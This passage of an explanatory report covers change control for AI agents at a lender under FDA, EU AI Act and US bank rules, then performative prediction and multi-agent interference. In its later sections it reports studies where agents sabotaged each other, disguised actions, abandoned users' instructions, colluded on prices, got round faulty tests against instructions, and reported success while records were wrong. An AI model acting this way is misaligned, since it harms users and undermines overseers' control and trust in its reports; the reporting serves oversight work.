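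Regulators can ease this problem by assessing some future changes along with the first version. A predetermined change is one that the developer describes and the assessor reviews in advance, so it needs no new approval later.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked this idea out in detail for medical devices that use AI. Changing an approved device generally requires a further application. Under a power that Congress granted in 2022, a manufacturer can skip this step if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan and the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts:

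- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application. The guidance isn't binding, but it includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

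The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance gives a hypothetical example of intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. If the original detected 90% and the margin were 2 points, the manufacturer would need statistical evidence that the new version detects more than 88%.

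In the first scenario, the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, tells users and records the change, but needs no new application. In the second, retraining does not change the false alarm rate or sensitivity, but the manufacturer finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer has to apply again because the plan covered neither the new claim nor a method for testing it.

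A change that the plan allows can still need a new application if the manufacturer tests it in a way the plan doesn't cover. In another of the FDA's examples, the plan allows a manufacturer to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it but has to use a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in the protocol, so the manufacturer needs a new application. For an agent's operator, the equivalent would be getting approval and then changing the answers the agent is tested against.

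The FDA also suggests questions a protocol should answer, such as how the manufacturer will notice worse results in particular groups of patients and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. None of the FDA's six examples involves an agent that chooses its own tools, so they offer little guidance on changes in how an agent uses its tools.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

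The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, and a new one after a substantial modification. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) carries it out, so "approval" means a documented self-assessment that authorities can inspect later.

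Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The logic is:

substantial = unplanned AND (affects compliance OR changes the purpose)

An unplanned switch from scoring sole traders to scoring job applicants would therefore count, but an unplanned on-screen spelling correction would not.

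Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. As Akhtyamov summarises it, changes to these systems are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. If engineers edit a system that doesn't learn, the provider relies instead on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23), and must also have described the change beforehand.

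Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to address any loops that remain. Suppose the lender's credit system for sole traders wrongly rejects most florists. The lender never finds out whether the rejected florists would have repaid, so a system that learns only from approved loans gets no evidence of its mistake. Describing the retraining in advance may satisfy Article 43(4), but the lender would still have to address the loop.

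These rules also help determine when a credit system in service before December 2027 loses its exemption from the high-risk duties. The exemption ends when the system's design changes significantly, which the Act's recitals treat as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An older system has no initial assessment in which its provider could have planned for changes, so the lender should probably write down the changes it intends to make before December 2027.

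The screening agent is probably not high-risk, because it checks who owns a company and doesn't judge whether a person can repay a loan. The lender could still use a predetermined change plan to approve updates internally, and an assessor could hold the lender to that plan.

### Retrieval, learning and drift

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, apply the definition to three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change.

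In their view, retrieving information within a documented design, choosing from a documented list of tools and adapting within one session are not substantial modifications, as long as the provider has foreseen, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks. The screening agent can therefore read a new watchlist every morning, even though each new name changes some of the correct answers. This reasoning would no longer cover the agent if somebody connected it to a news search that the documentation didn't mention.

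Learning after deployment may count as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test it. Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider document whether the system is meant to keep learning, whether this changes the deployed copy, and how human corrections affect it. A provider can't list everything a model will learn, but it can specify in advance which edits are allowed and what test they must pass. Akhtyamov proposes this for systems that edit their own harness, using the admission test from his simulation. No supervisory authority has reviewed the proposal. It would be harder to apply to a language model that writes new instructions in free text, because nobody could list the possible edits beforehand.

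Unplanned drift is the hardest case. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, or build up memories that gradually change what it does, without any engineer making a decision that could trigger a review. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guide to product rules, a software change creates a new product if it alters the product's functions or performance in an unanticipated way, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if somebody then supplies the product or puts it into service. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits separate updates rather than drift, which is continuous and may involve no new release.

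### The claim that untraceable drift is unlawful

Nannini and colleagues conclude that, under current law, high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot go on the EU market. They argue that a provider who can't detect when an agent departs from the behaviour that was assessed can't show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release.

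The claim gets the timing wrong, because the AI Act's high-risk duties did not apply when the paper came out in April 2026 and still don't. The paper itself says elsewhere that the requirements bind systems placed on the market "after the applicable dates". For a credit agent, the claim can be true of the AI Act only from December 2027. Other laws already apply, such as the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, but the paper's argument doesn't rely on them.

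An agent that keeps no record of its actions or of changes to its memory would probably fail the logging requirement whether or not it drifted. The legal reasoning is less convincing for an agent with complete logs whose behaviour changes for reasons nobody can explain. Its provider could argue that the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and that regular audits show error rates within the declared limits. An authority could reply that the Act also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, and that an average error rate can hide a serious change in a small group of cases.

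Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, adopt the idea of runtime drift but argue that autonomous AI weakens two assumptions behind regulation, that the people responsible for a system can foresee its risks and that they can control them. This is awkward for Article 3(23), which depends on what the provider foresaw. Knowledge of the risks is also split among the model's developer and the companies that adapt and use it. On a strict reading, the claim might exclude any high-risk agent that runs on a rented model, since none of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined let outsiders verify which model they receive.

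The technical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper cites Rath's Agent Stability Index as an empirical demonstration that drift is measurable, but Rath's figures come from simulation. It also proposes a minimum set of measures that could achieve compliance, while saying that no tools have yet been published for demonstrating conformity despite drift in multi-agent systems. By early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standards were still in draft. The claim is therefore a plausible prediction about badly documented agents, but it isn't settled law for every agent that drifts.

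### Versioned records as evidence

Nannini and colleagues propose measures that are useful even if their broader claim is wrong. The provider saves versions of the agent's tool list, memory and rules at fixed intervals, compares the agent's behaviour with results from the original assessment, and reassesses the agent when the difference exceeds a set limit. A written procedure then determines whether the change is a substantial modification. Without such records, nobody can distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs.

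They also want a record of human oversight while the system is in use, including who received a warning, what that person decided and why. The system would assign a level of oversight to every action it proposes. If each of the lender's 300 daily alerts took 50 steps, the system would propose 15,000 actions a day. Software can log that many, but people could make decisions on only a small fraction of them.

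An inspector also needs to know that nobody has altered the records, so Akhtyamov's system links them in a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing even one letter almost certainly produces a different code. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so deleting or reordering records in the middle breaks the chain. All 43,814 records from his experiments passed a check for such breaks.

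A hash chain has limits as evidence. Someone with full access could rewrite the entire log and recalculate every hash, or delete the latest records. The lender could make such tampering detectable by sending the newest hash to an outside auditor every day. The chain also can't show that a record was true when it was written. It can't reproduce an old decision either, because the same harness may behave differently after the supplier changes the model or a tool returns new data. To make that possible, Akhtyamov recommends also storing the model version, its settings and the responses from its tools.

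### Guidance for American banks

American banks face no comparable approval step under the main federal guidance on models. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies jointly issued this guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026. It replaced the general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

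A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for any tool outside the guidance. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. It might therefore cover a large American bank's old statistical name-matching software, but not the agent that replaces it or the code that multiplies ownership stakes.

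The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance creates no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. Banks must still follow the law, and supervisors can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank could also apply the guidance's principles to its agents. One principle is that independent experts with enough influence to change a model should challenge it. Another is that in urgent cases a bank may use a model before finishing its validation, if it tells the people affected about the limitations and applies controls such as closer monitoring.

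The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In October 2026, Akhtyamov described this request as still forthcoming, and it doesn't appear to have come out by early December. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

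The closest federal follow-up is from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework for OCC bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, and the OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology is. For example, a basic agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text.

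According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess an agent after a material change and document again what the agent can access, what it may do and when a person must step in. The framework imposes no requirements on banks, so a bank that wants consistent decisions would be wise to define "material" before anyone proposes changing an agent.

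### A sample entry for the screening agent

The lender could write an entry for changes to the ownership threshold, using the FDA's three parts as a model. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the threshold in line with EU law; the agent's task stays the same |
| Permitted edits | The sector, the dates and the threshold (between 10% and 25%) in the table that the code reads, once the EU has published a rule requiring the change |
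| Test set | 400 alerts that call for a flag under the new rule and 600 that don't, including at least 100 whose correct answer has changed |
| Test thresholds | At most 12 missed flags and 20 false positives; every boundary case correct; no more regressions on unaffected cases than a rerun of the unchanged agent produces |
| Sign-off | The compliance officer approves the rule, and a second person checks the sector and dates |
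| Rollback | If people find four or more errors in the first 50 alerts from the affected sector, restore the previous version within an hour and send all alerts from that sector to people |
| Reporting | Log the edit and test results before installation; tell reviewers the same day; report the results of the first 50 alerts to the head of compliance |
| Impact | For a 15% mining threshold, about 15 more flags a year; the main risk is a wrong sector or date that nobody notices |

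The limit is 12 missed flags because an agent that missed 5% of flags would have less than a 4% chance of missing 12 or fewer out of 400. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. An agent that misses 2% would pass this part of the test about 94% of the time. With only 100 such alerts, the lender could allow just one missed flag for similar assurance, and the same agent would pass only 40% of the time.

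The lender also needs enough alerts whose correct answer has changed. If only 12 of the 400 involved holdings between 15% and 25%, an agent that ignored the new threshold could miss all 12 and still meet the limit.

The rollback trigger allows for ordinary errors. An agent with a 2% error rate would make four or more errors in 50 alerts less than 2% of the time, while one with a 10% error rate would do so about 75% of the time. At six mining alerts a day, checking 50 alerts would take just over eight days. The previous version applies the old law, so after a rollback people have to handle the mining alerts until engineers have fixed the new version.

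The following edits show where the entry's limits lie.

| Proposed edit | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the mining threshold to 15% | Yes | The edit is within the permitted range |
| Postpone the start date after the EU does so | Yes | The entry includes dates |
| Lower a threshold to 5% | No | The permitted range ends at 10% |
| Lower the mining threshold to 15% after testing 100 alerts | No | The lender hasn't followed the test protocol |
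| Check who controls a company through contracts | No | This needs a new component and new test cases |
| Move to the supplier's next model | No | This could affect every decision |
| Let the agent remember to clear all family trusts | No | The entry doesn't permit changes to memory |
| Use the flags to score sole traders for credit | No | This changes the agent's purpose |

An edit outside the entry needs a fresh decision, but even for a high-risk system it would be a substantial modification only if it also affected compliance or changed the system's purpose. Using the screening agent for credit scoring would clearly change its purpose and could make it high-risk for the first time. A new model would need testing to determine whether it affected compliance.

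The lender could write separate entries for some of these edits. It should write one for replacing the model soon, because the supplier may give only 60 days' notice before retiring the current one. That entry should require the full test set, the canary tasks and separate results for long ownership chains. It can set the standard that any replacement must meet, even though it can't name a model that doesn't exist yet. A broader entry, such as "improve the agent when necessary", would save the lender from asking for approval again, but would give an assessor nothing specific to approve.

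## Agents that change their own environment and disrupt each other

A tested and approved update can cause the next shift. For example, owners may respond to a lower threshold by trimming their stakes again. An operator with several agents has a similar problem inside its own business, because each agent relies on files, queues and records that the others keep changing.

### Predictions that change the outcome

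A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the operator uses that model. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures the model's error on a case *z*. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

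θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces.

Suppose a lender predicts that a group of borrowers will pay θ days late, and charges more interest the later it expects them to be. Without the extra interest, they would average 10 days late. Each predicted day of delay adds *e* days to the average, because higher interest makes the bills harder to pay, so the average is 10 + *e*θ. At every retraining, the lender sets θ to the last average, which minimises squared error on the latest data.

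| | First model | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | Settles at 20 |
| *e* = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | Grows without limit |
| *e* = −1.2 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 | Swings more and more widely |

With *e* = 0.5, the stable point is 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The last row could describe a lender that sends reminders to borrowers it expects to be late, so that a high prediction makes them pay sooner. (Negative numbers mean early payment.)

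Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, (*y* − θ)², γ and β are both 2, so in this example *e* has to lie between −1 and 1. The proof doesn't cover large language models because their losses lack the required shape, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related results for retraining them.

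An operator can estimate *e* from its own records if nothing else has changed, because each retraining moves the model *e* times as far as the one before. Moves of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 days mean that *e* is 0.5. If the moves are growing, the operator should turn off automatic retraining. In some cases, it helps to move the model only halfway to the new average each time. With *e* = −1.2, the predictions then go from 10 to 4, 4.6 and 4.5, and settle. With *e* = 1.2, they still grow without limit, but more slowly.

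A model can reach a stable point and still do harm. At the stable point of 20, the lender's predictions are accurate, so accuracy checks would reveal no problem, but the borrowers pay 10 days later than they would have without the predictions. Choosing the model with the lowest error can be even worse. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads with 75% probability, which is exactly right. A model that predicts 83% raises the true probability to only 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because the outcomes have become more predictable. Similarly, a bank that judged its model by accuracy alone could end up favouring predictions that drive risky customers into default.

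Sometimes the operator wants the prediction to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, the predictions look wrong. Unless the data also recorded who had received help, a model retrained on the results would learn that the warning signs are harmless, and the schools would stop helping the pupils who need it.

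In other cases there is no stable point. Suppose the lender investigates a share θ of holdings just below the threshold, and resets θ each quarter to the share that a later audit finds to be evasion. If every owner evades when θ is below one half and none evades when it is one half or more, the lender will alternate forever between investigating all of these holdings and none of them. It would do better to keep θ at one half than to reset it each quarter.

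### Several agents learning from the same people

Other operators' agents are part of the environment too. Suppose several lenders serve the same borrowers and each lender's predictions have an influence of 0.3, so the average delay is 10 + 0.3 × (θ₁ + θ₂ + …). One lender retraining alone would settle at about 14 days, two would settle at 25, and three at 100. With four, the combined influence is 1.2, so the predictions would grow without limit. Yet each lender could measure its own influence, find it well below 1 and conclude that retraining was safe.

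*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves a similar result for simple models that learn in small steps. If the steps are small enough for a given combined influence, the models converge. But for any fixed step size, a large enough combined influence can produce chaos, in which tiny starting differences lead to completely different paths. Adding more learners can be enough to cause this. The theorem covers linear models whose predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction, so it can't be used to work out how many lenders would be too many. But it does mean that no lender can rule out the problem by testing only its own model, though a regulator that saw all of the lenders' data might be able to.

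### Whether exploiting a pattern destroys it

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue more broadly that the harder an agent exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster people and other agents adapt and make those patterns obsolete. They call an agent's optimisation self-undermining if a change that improves its results on past data worsens its results in use.

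For example, the screening agent might learn that watchlisted owners often register their companies through one agency. Giving this clue more weight would catch 10 more owners a year if nobody reacted. But owners might notice and switch agencies, and the lender would then miss 12 whom it had already been catching with this clue. Overall, it would catch 2 fewer owners a year, although a test on past alerts would still show a gain of 10.

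The formal argument adds these two effects together. It assumes that others respond in their own interest, that their responses change smoothly, that the pattern depends on their current behaviour, and that their responses harm the agent's results. If the responses are also strong enough, the harm outweighs the gain. The result depends mainly on this last condition, and the proof doesn't show how often it holds. Trivedi and colleagues expect the effect to be small for less capable systems.

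The other conditions also fail in many ordinary cases. A register's file format doesn't depend on what owners do, so an agent can exploit it without provoking anyone. Pupils who graduate after receiving help aren't harming the school. An agent can also do harm without undermining itself. For example, when sellers' pricing agents adapt to each other and all charge more, the sellers profit at the expense of only their customers.

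Even where the argument applies, the agent may still be useful. The threshold forces a watchlisted owner to give up shares or risk a flag, and some will find giving up shares too expensive. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, applicants change their details more when doing so is easy, so the lender should rely on facts that are hard to change. Similarly, control of a company is harder to give up than a 1% stake, which an owner can easily move to a cousin.

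Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that an agent could predict how others will respond: a new system creates situations with no precedent, people may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many combinations of responses to model. These are good reasons to distrust a complete forecast, but the lender can expect stakes of 24.9% without one. It can also look for this response in its files. If stakes between 24% and 25% become more common and stakes between 25% and 26% become rarer by a similar number, owners are probably trimming their holdings. A drift alarm might catch the change, but wouldn't reveal its cause.

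### Four ways agents disrupt each other

Agents can also interfere with each other directly, and the remedy depends on the kind of interference. One incident can involve more than one kind.

| Problem | Example at the lender | What to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Two agents have incompatible instructions for the customer database | One owner per resource, a shared record of intentions |
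| Contention for resources | Sixty agents query the company register at 9:00 | Quotas, randomised timing, locks |
| Identical choices | Every agent misreads the same kind of ownership chart | Varied models |
| Spreading habits | One agent closes alerts without checking the register, and others copy it | Checking work before other agents can see it |

### Conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program in three different languages. Nobody told them about each other. Each model tested had 120 runs of up to four hours.

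With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. This is some evidence against the view that more capable models will be less cooperative, but the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

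Agents can reach a truce without giving their users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. Nobody had authorised the agents to choose a language. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents did ask for a human to step in, but they should have done so at the start.

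The simplest remedy is to let only one agent change each resource and to send any conflicting request to a person. The harness should enforce this through access rights, since agents with full administrator rights can override an instruction. A second experiment suggests that separation works. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, proposed 980 changes in one 80-agent run and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. All of the games were bad, so smooth coordination didn't guarantee a good result.

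Putting one agent in charge had mixed results. In the game experiment, naming a chief executive or assigning roles made little difference. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that each served a different user with a single agent that served everyone. The group got worse results with separate agents in all four simulated settings. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the separate agents shared a budget. For group food orders, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped more. If several departments want something from the lender's database, one agent for all of them may therefore work better than one for each.

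With a shared record of intentions, agents state what they plan to change before they change it. *ATM* (2026) proposes a design in which a checker then lets compatible changes go ahead together, puts others in order and blocks the rest. This would have revealed the three rewriting jobs before any agent wrote a line. It adds a step before each change and works only if every agent has to use it. Agents can also coordinate by watching shared files and skipping work that others have done, as in *CodeCRDT* (2025), but edits that fit together as text can still conflict in meaning.

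### Contention for resources

Agents can get in each other's way even when their goals are compatible. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but doesn't report testing one on the queue.

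The queue can enforce a quota without the agents' agreement by rejecting excess requests. If the lender has 20 agents and the register allows 100 searches a minute, each agent could have five. This wastes capacity when one agent has no work while another is waiting to search. Letting agents borrow unused searches reduces the waste but takes more software to manage.

Randomised timing helps when demand comes in bursts. Suppose 60 agents all send a request at 9:00 and the register accepts 10 a second. It rejects 50, and if those 50 all retry five seconds later, it rejects 40. If each agent instead picks a random second in the first minute, the register receives one request a second on average and almost never more than 10. The agents then wait half a minute on average. Randomising can't help if total demand exceeds capacity, because there are then too many requests even when they are spread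 evenly.

Shared data causes a less obvious kind of conflict. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that had to repair every service running a faulty version of a program, and another that had to make a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the original service's version before the first had repaired that service. Both agents did their tasks correctly and reported success, but the trial copy still ran the faulty version. Giving each resource one owner wouldn't have prevented the error, because neither agent had changed anything that belonged to the other.

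The same thing could happen at the lender, where each agent writes only to its own records. The screening agent checks a company's owners at 10:00 and clears the company. At 10:02, a records agent adds a new owner with a 30% stake, and at 10:05 a third agent sends a loan offer because the company has been cleared.

Lyu and colleagues compared ways to prevent this on ten pairs of tasks they had designed to conflict. A joint run counted as correct only if its result matched what the agents would have produced working one after the other, in either order. Without coordination, 13% of runs were correct.

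| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Text processed compared with taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Locks: an agent reserves data until it finishes | 1.04 times | Higher |
| Restarts: an agent starts again if its data changed | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| Notifications: the system tells an agent what changed, and the agent repairs its work | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Locks saved almost no time because agents read widely before they act, so each often locked something the other needed. Notifications were much faster, but in 5 of 100 runs the agent misjudged whether a change mattered. A lender might accept that error rate for a draft letter but not for a screening decision. These figures come from tests of two agents using one inexpensive model, and locks would waste less time on tasks that rarely conflict. Before an irreversible action, such as a payment, Lyu and colleagues' system makes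 an agent wait until the agents ahead of it have finished. The lender's agents should wait in the same way before paying out a loan.

Overlapping work is already common in software. In a curated set of 33,596 changes proposed by coding agents, 79% were open at the same time as another agent's change to the same project, according to figures cited in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026).

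### Identical choices

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice where people would differ. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name. Duplicate branch names are only a nuisance, but if one copy of the screening agent misreads a type of ownership chart, the others probably will too.

The lender could reduce shared mistakes by using different models. If three models each misread 10% of charts independently, a majority vote would be wrong on 2.8%, compared with about 10% for three copies that always make the same mistake. Real models learn from similar data, so the improvement would be smaller. The lender would also have to test and update three models.

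Using a mix of different models doesn't always help when agents share a resource. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve more than about half, groups of different models that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When it could serve fewer, they overloaded it more often than agents that chose at random whether to use it, with a probability matched to its capacity. These models are tiny and old, so the exact threshold may be different for current agents.

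In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), groups of four agents shared a resource with room for two. Groups using large models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for small models, though the groups may have differed in ways other than model size. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to use the resource, they would have overloaded it 31% of the time. When capacity is scarce, adding a random number generator to the harness may therefore work better than using a more capable model.

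Similar choices by agents can also profit their operators and harm everybody else. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they had no channel and could only watch the public listings. A ban on private messages would therefore not stop rival lenders' agents from keeping interest rates high, and a shared record of intentions would make it easier for them to collude. An operator with a pricing agent should have a person compare its prices with costs, because high profits can come from collusion as well as from good pricing.

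### Habits that spread

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to test whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its answer was faulty and rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

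When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so an operator can't judge whether a model is safe by who made it.

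Rejecting cheats didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated as well, possibly because a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to do it. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After these early warnings, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after later ones.

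Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. Within three rounds of seeing one planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. But none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the next problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%). The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

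Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads between agents in real work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues also saw unsafe practices pass between agents during a two-week trial, but they were looking for examples and didn't estimate a rate.

The lender's agents could pick up a bad habit from shared case notes. If one agent closes alerts after an empty search result and the system marks them "completed", the others have a reason to do the same. The lender should check a sample of the notes against the register before other agents can see them, and start a new conversation for each alert. Vaid recommends a similar delay, with work marked as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the record also seems sensible, but Vaid leaves it to future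 research to test whether that stops the habit from spreading.

Separating agents completely would also stop them from sharing useful discoveries. When Anthropic had agents look for security flaws, 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, using about a quarter as much text. Much of the difference came from the forum agents' larger budget and from their searching more of the code. But both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so each found some that the other missed.

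### Testing a population of agents

Testing each agent alone can miss all of these problems. If agents in a team of 16 cheated independently at Vaid's solo rate of 7%, at least one would cheat in 69% of teams, and the others could then see how it was done. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates, and each agent knew only some of the facts. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time.

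The lender should first list which agents read or change the same things, including agents that belong to suppliers and customers. It can then run each pair in a copy of its systems, one after the other in both orders. Next, it can run the two agents together with different starting times. If the final records from a joint run match those from neither of the sequential runs, the agents have interfered with each other. The number of pairs grows quickly as agents are added, so the lender should begin with the pairs that share the most data.

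Next it should test the whole population under pressure, for example by halving the register's capacity, giving two agents incompatible instructions, or adding an agent that closes alerts without checking them. Besides each agent's success rate, the test should measure the final state of the records, the total number of requests, and how many agents ask a person for help in the same hour. Agents may report success while the records are wrong, as happened in several of Shapira and colleagues' cases.

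In Anthropic's game experiment, the share of changes that agents completed fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for the older models. A trial with five agents is therefore weak evidence of how 100 will perform after launch. The lender should add agents in stages and repeat the tests at each stage.

It also needs many separate runs, because agents in the same run influence each other. One run with 256 agents is closer to one observation than to 256. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens in fewer than 5% of runs, the lender needs 59 runs in a row without one (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). That many runs may be practical for a simulated morning but not for a simulated year, which means long tests can find problems but can't establish that they are rare.

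Trivedi and colleagues call for dynamic evaluation, in which the people and agents that a system deals with adapt to it during the test. For example, the lender could simulate 100 watchlisted owners with stakes of 30%. In the first round, the agent flags them all. Before the second, each owner sees the result and cuts his stake to 24.9% if he can. If 60 do, an agent that checks only shares will flag 40, but it would still flag all 100 in an ordinary test, where the cases don't react to the agent. An agent that also checks who controls each company might still catch most of the 60.

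The result depends on how quickly the simulated owners learn and whether they anticipate the lender's next move, so someone has to compare their behaviour with real files. According to Trivedi and colleagues, no current method meets all their requirements for such tests.

People also think of things that no simulation includes. Shapira and colleagues gave twenty researchers two weeks to interact with a small group of agents and try to break them. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. The agents had unusually broad permissions, and the setup didn't follow the software maker's security advice, so the trial doesn't show how a well-protected system would behave. The lender could run a similar exercise with invented customers and no access to real accounts, and add each failure to its regular tests.

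## Limiting the damage from events nobody planned for

No list, test or simulation covers every event, but the operator can limit the harm an agent does before somebody understands what has happened. Suppose a cyberattack takes the company register offline for two weeks. Even if the lender never imagined such an attack, it can decide in advance how many companies the agent may clear in an hour, which of the agent's actions people can undo, and when the agent has to stop.

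### What agents do when something ordinary breaks

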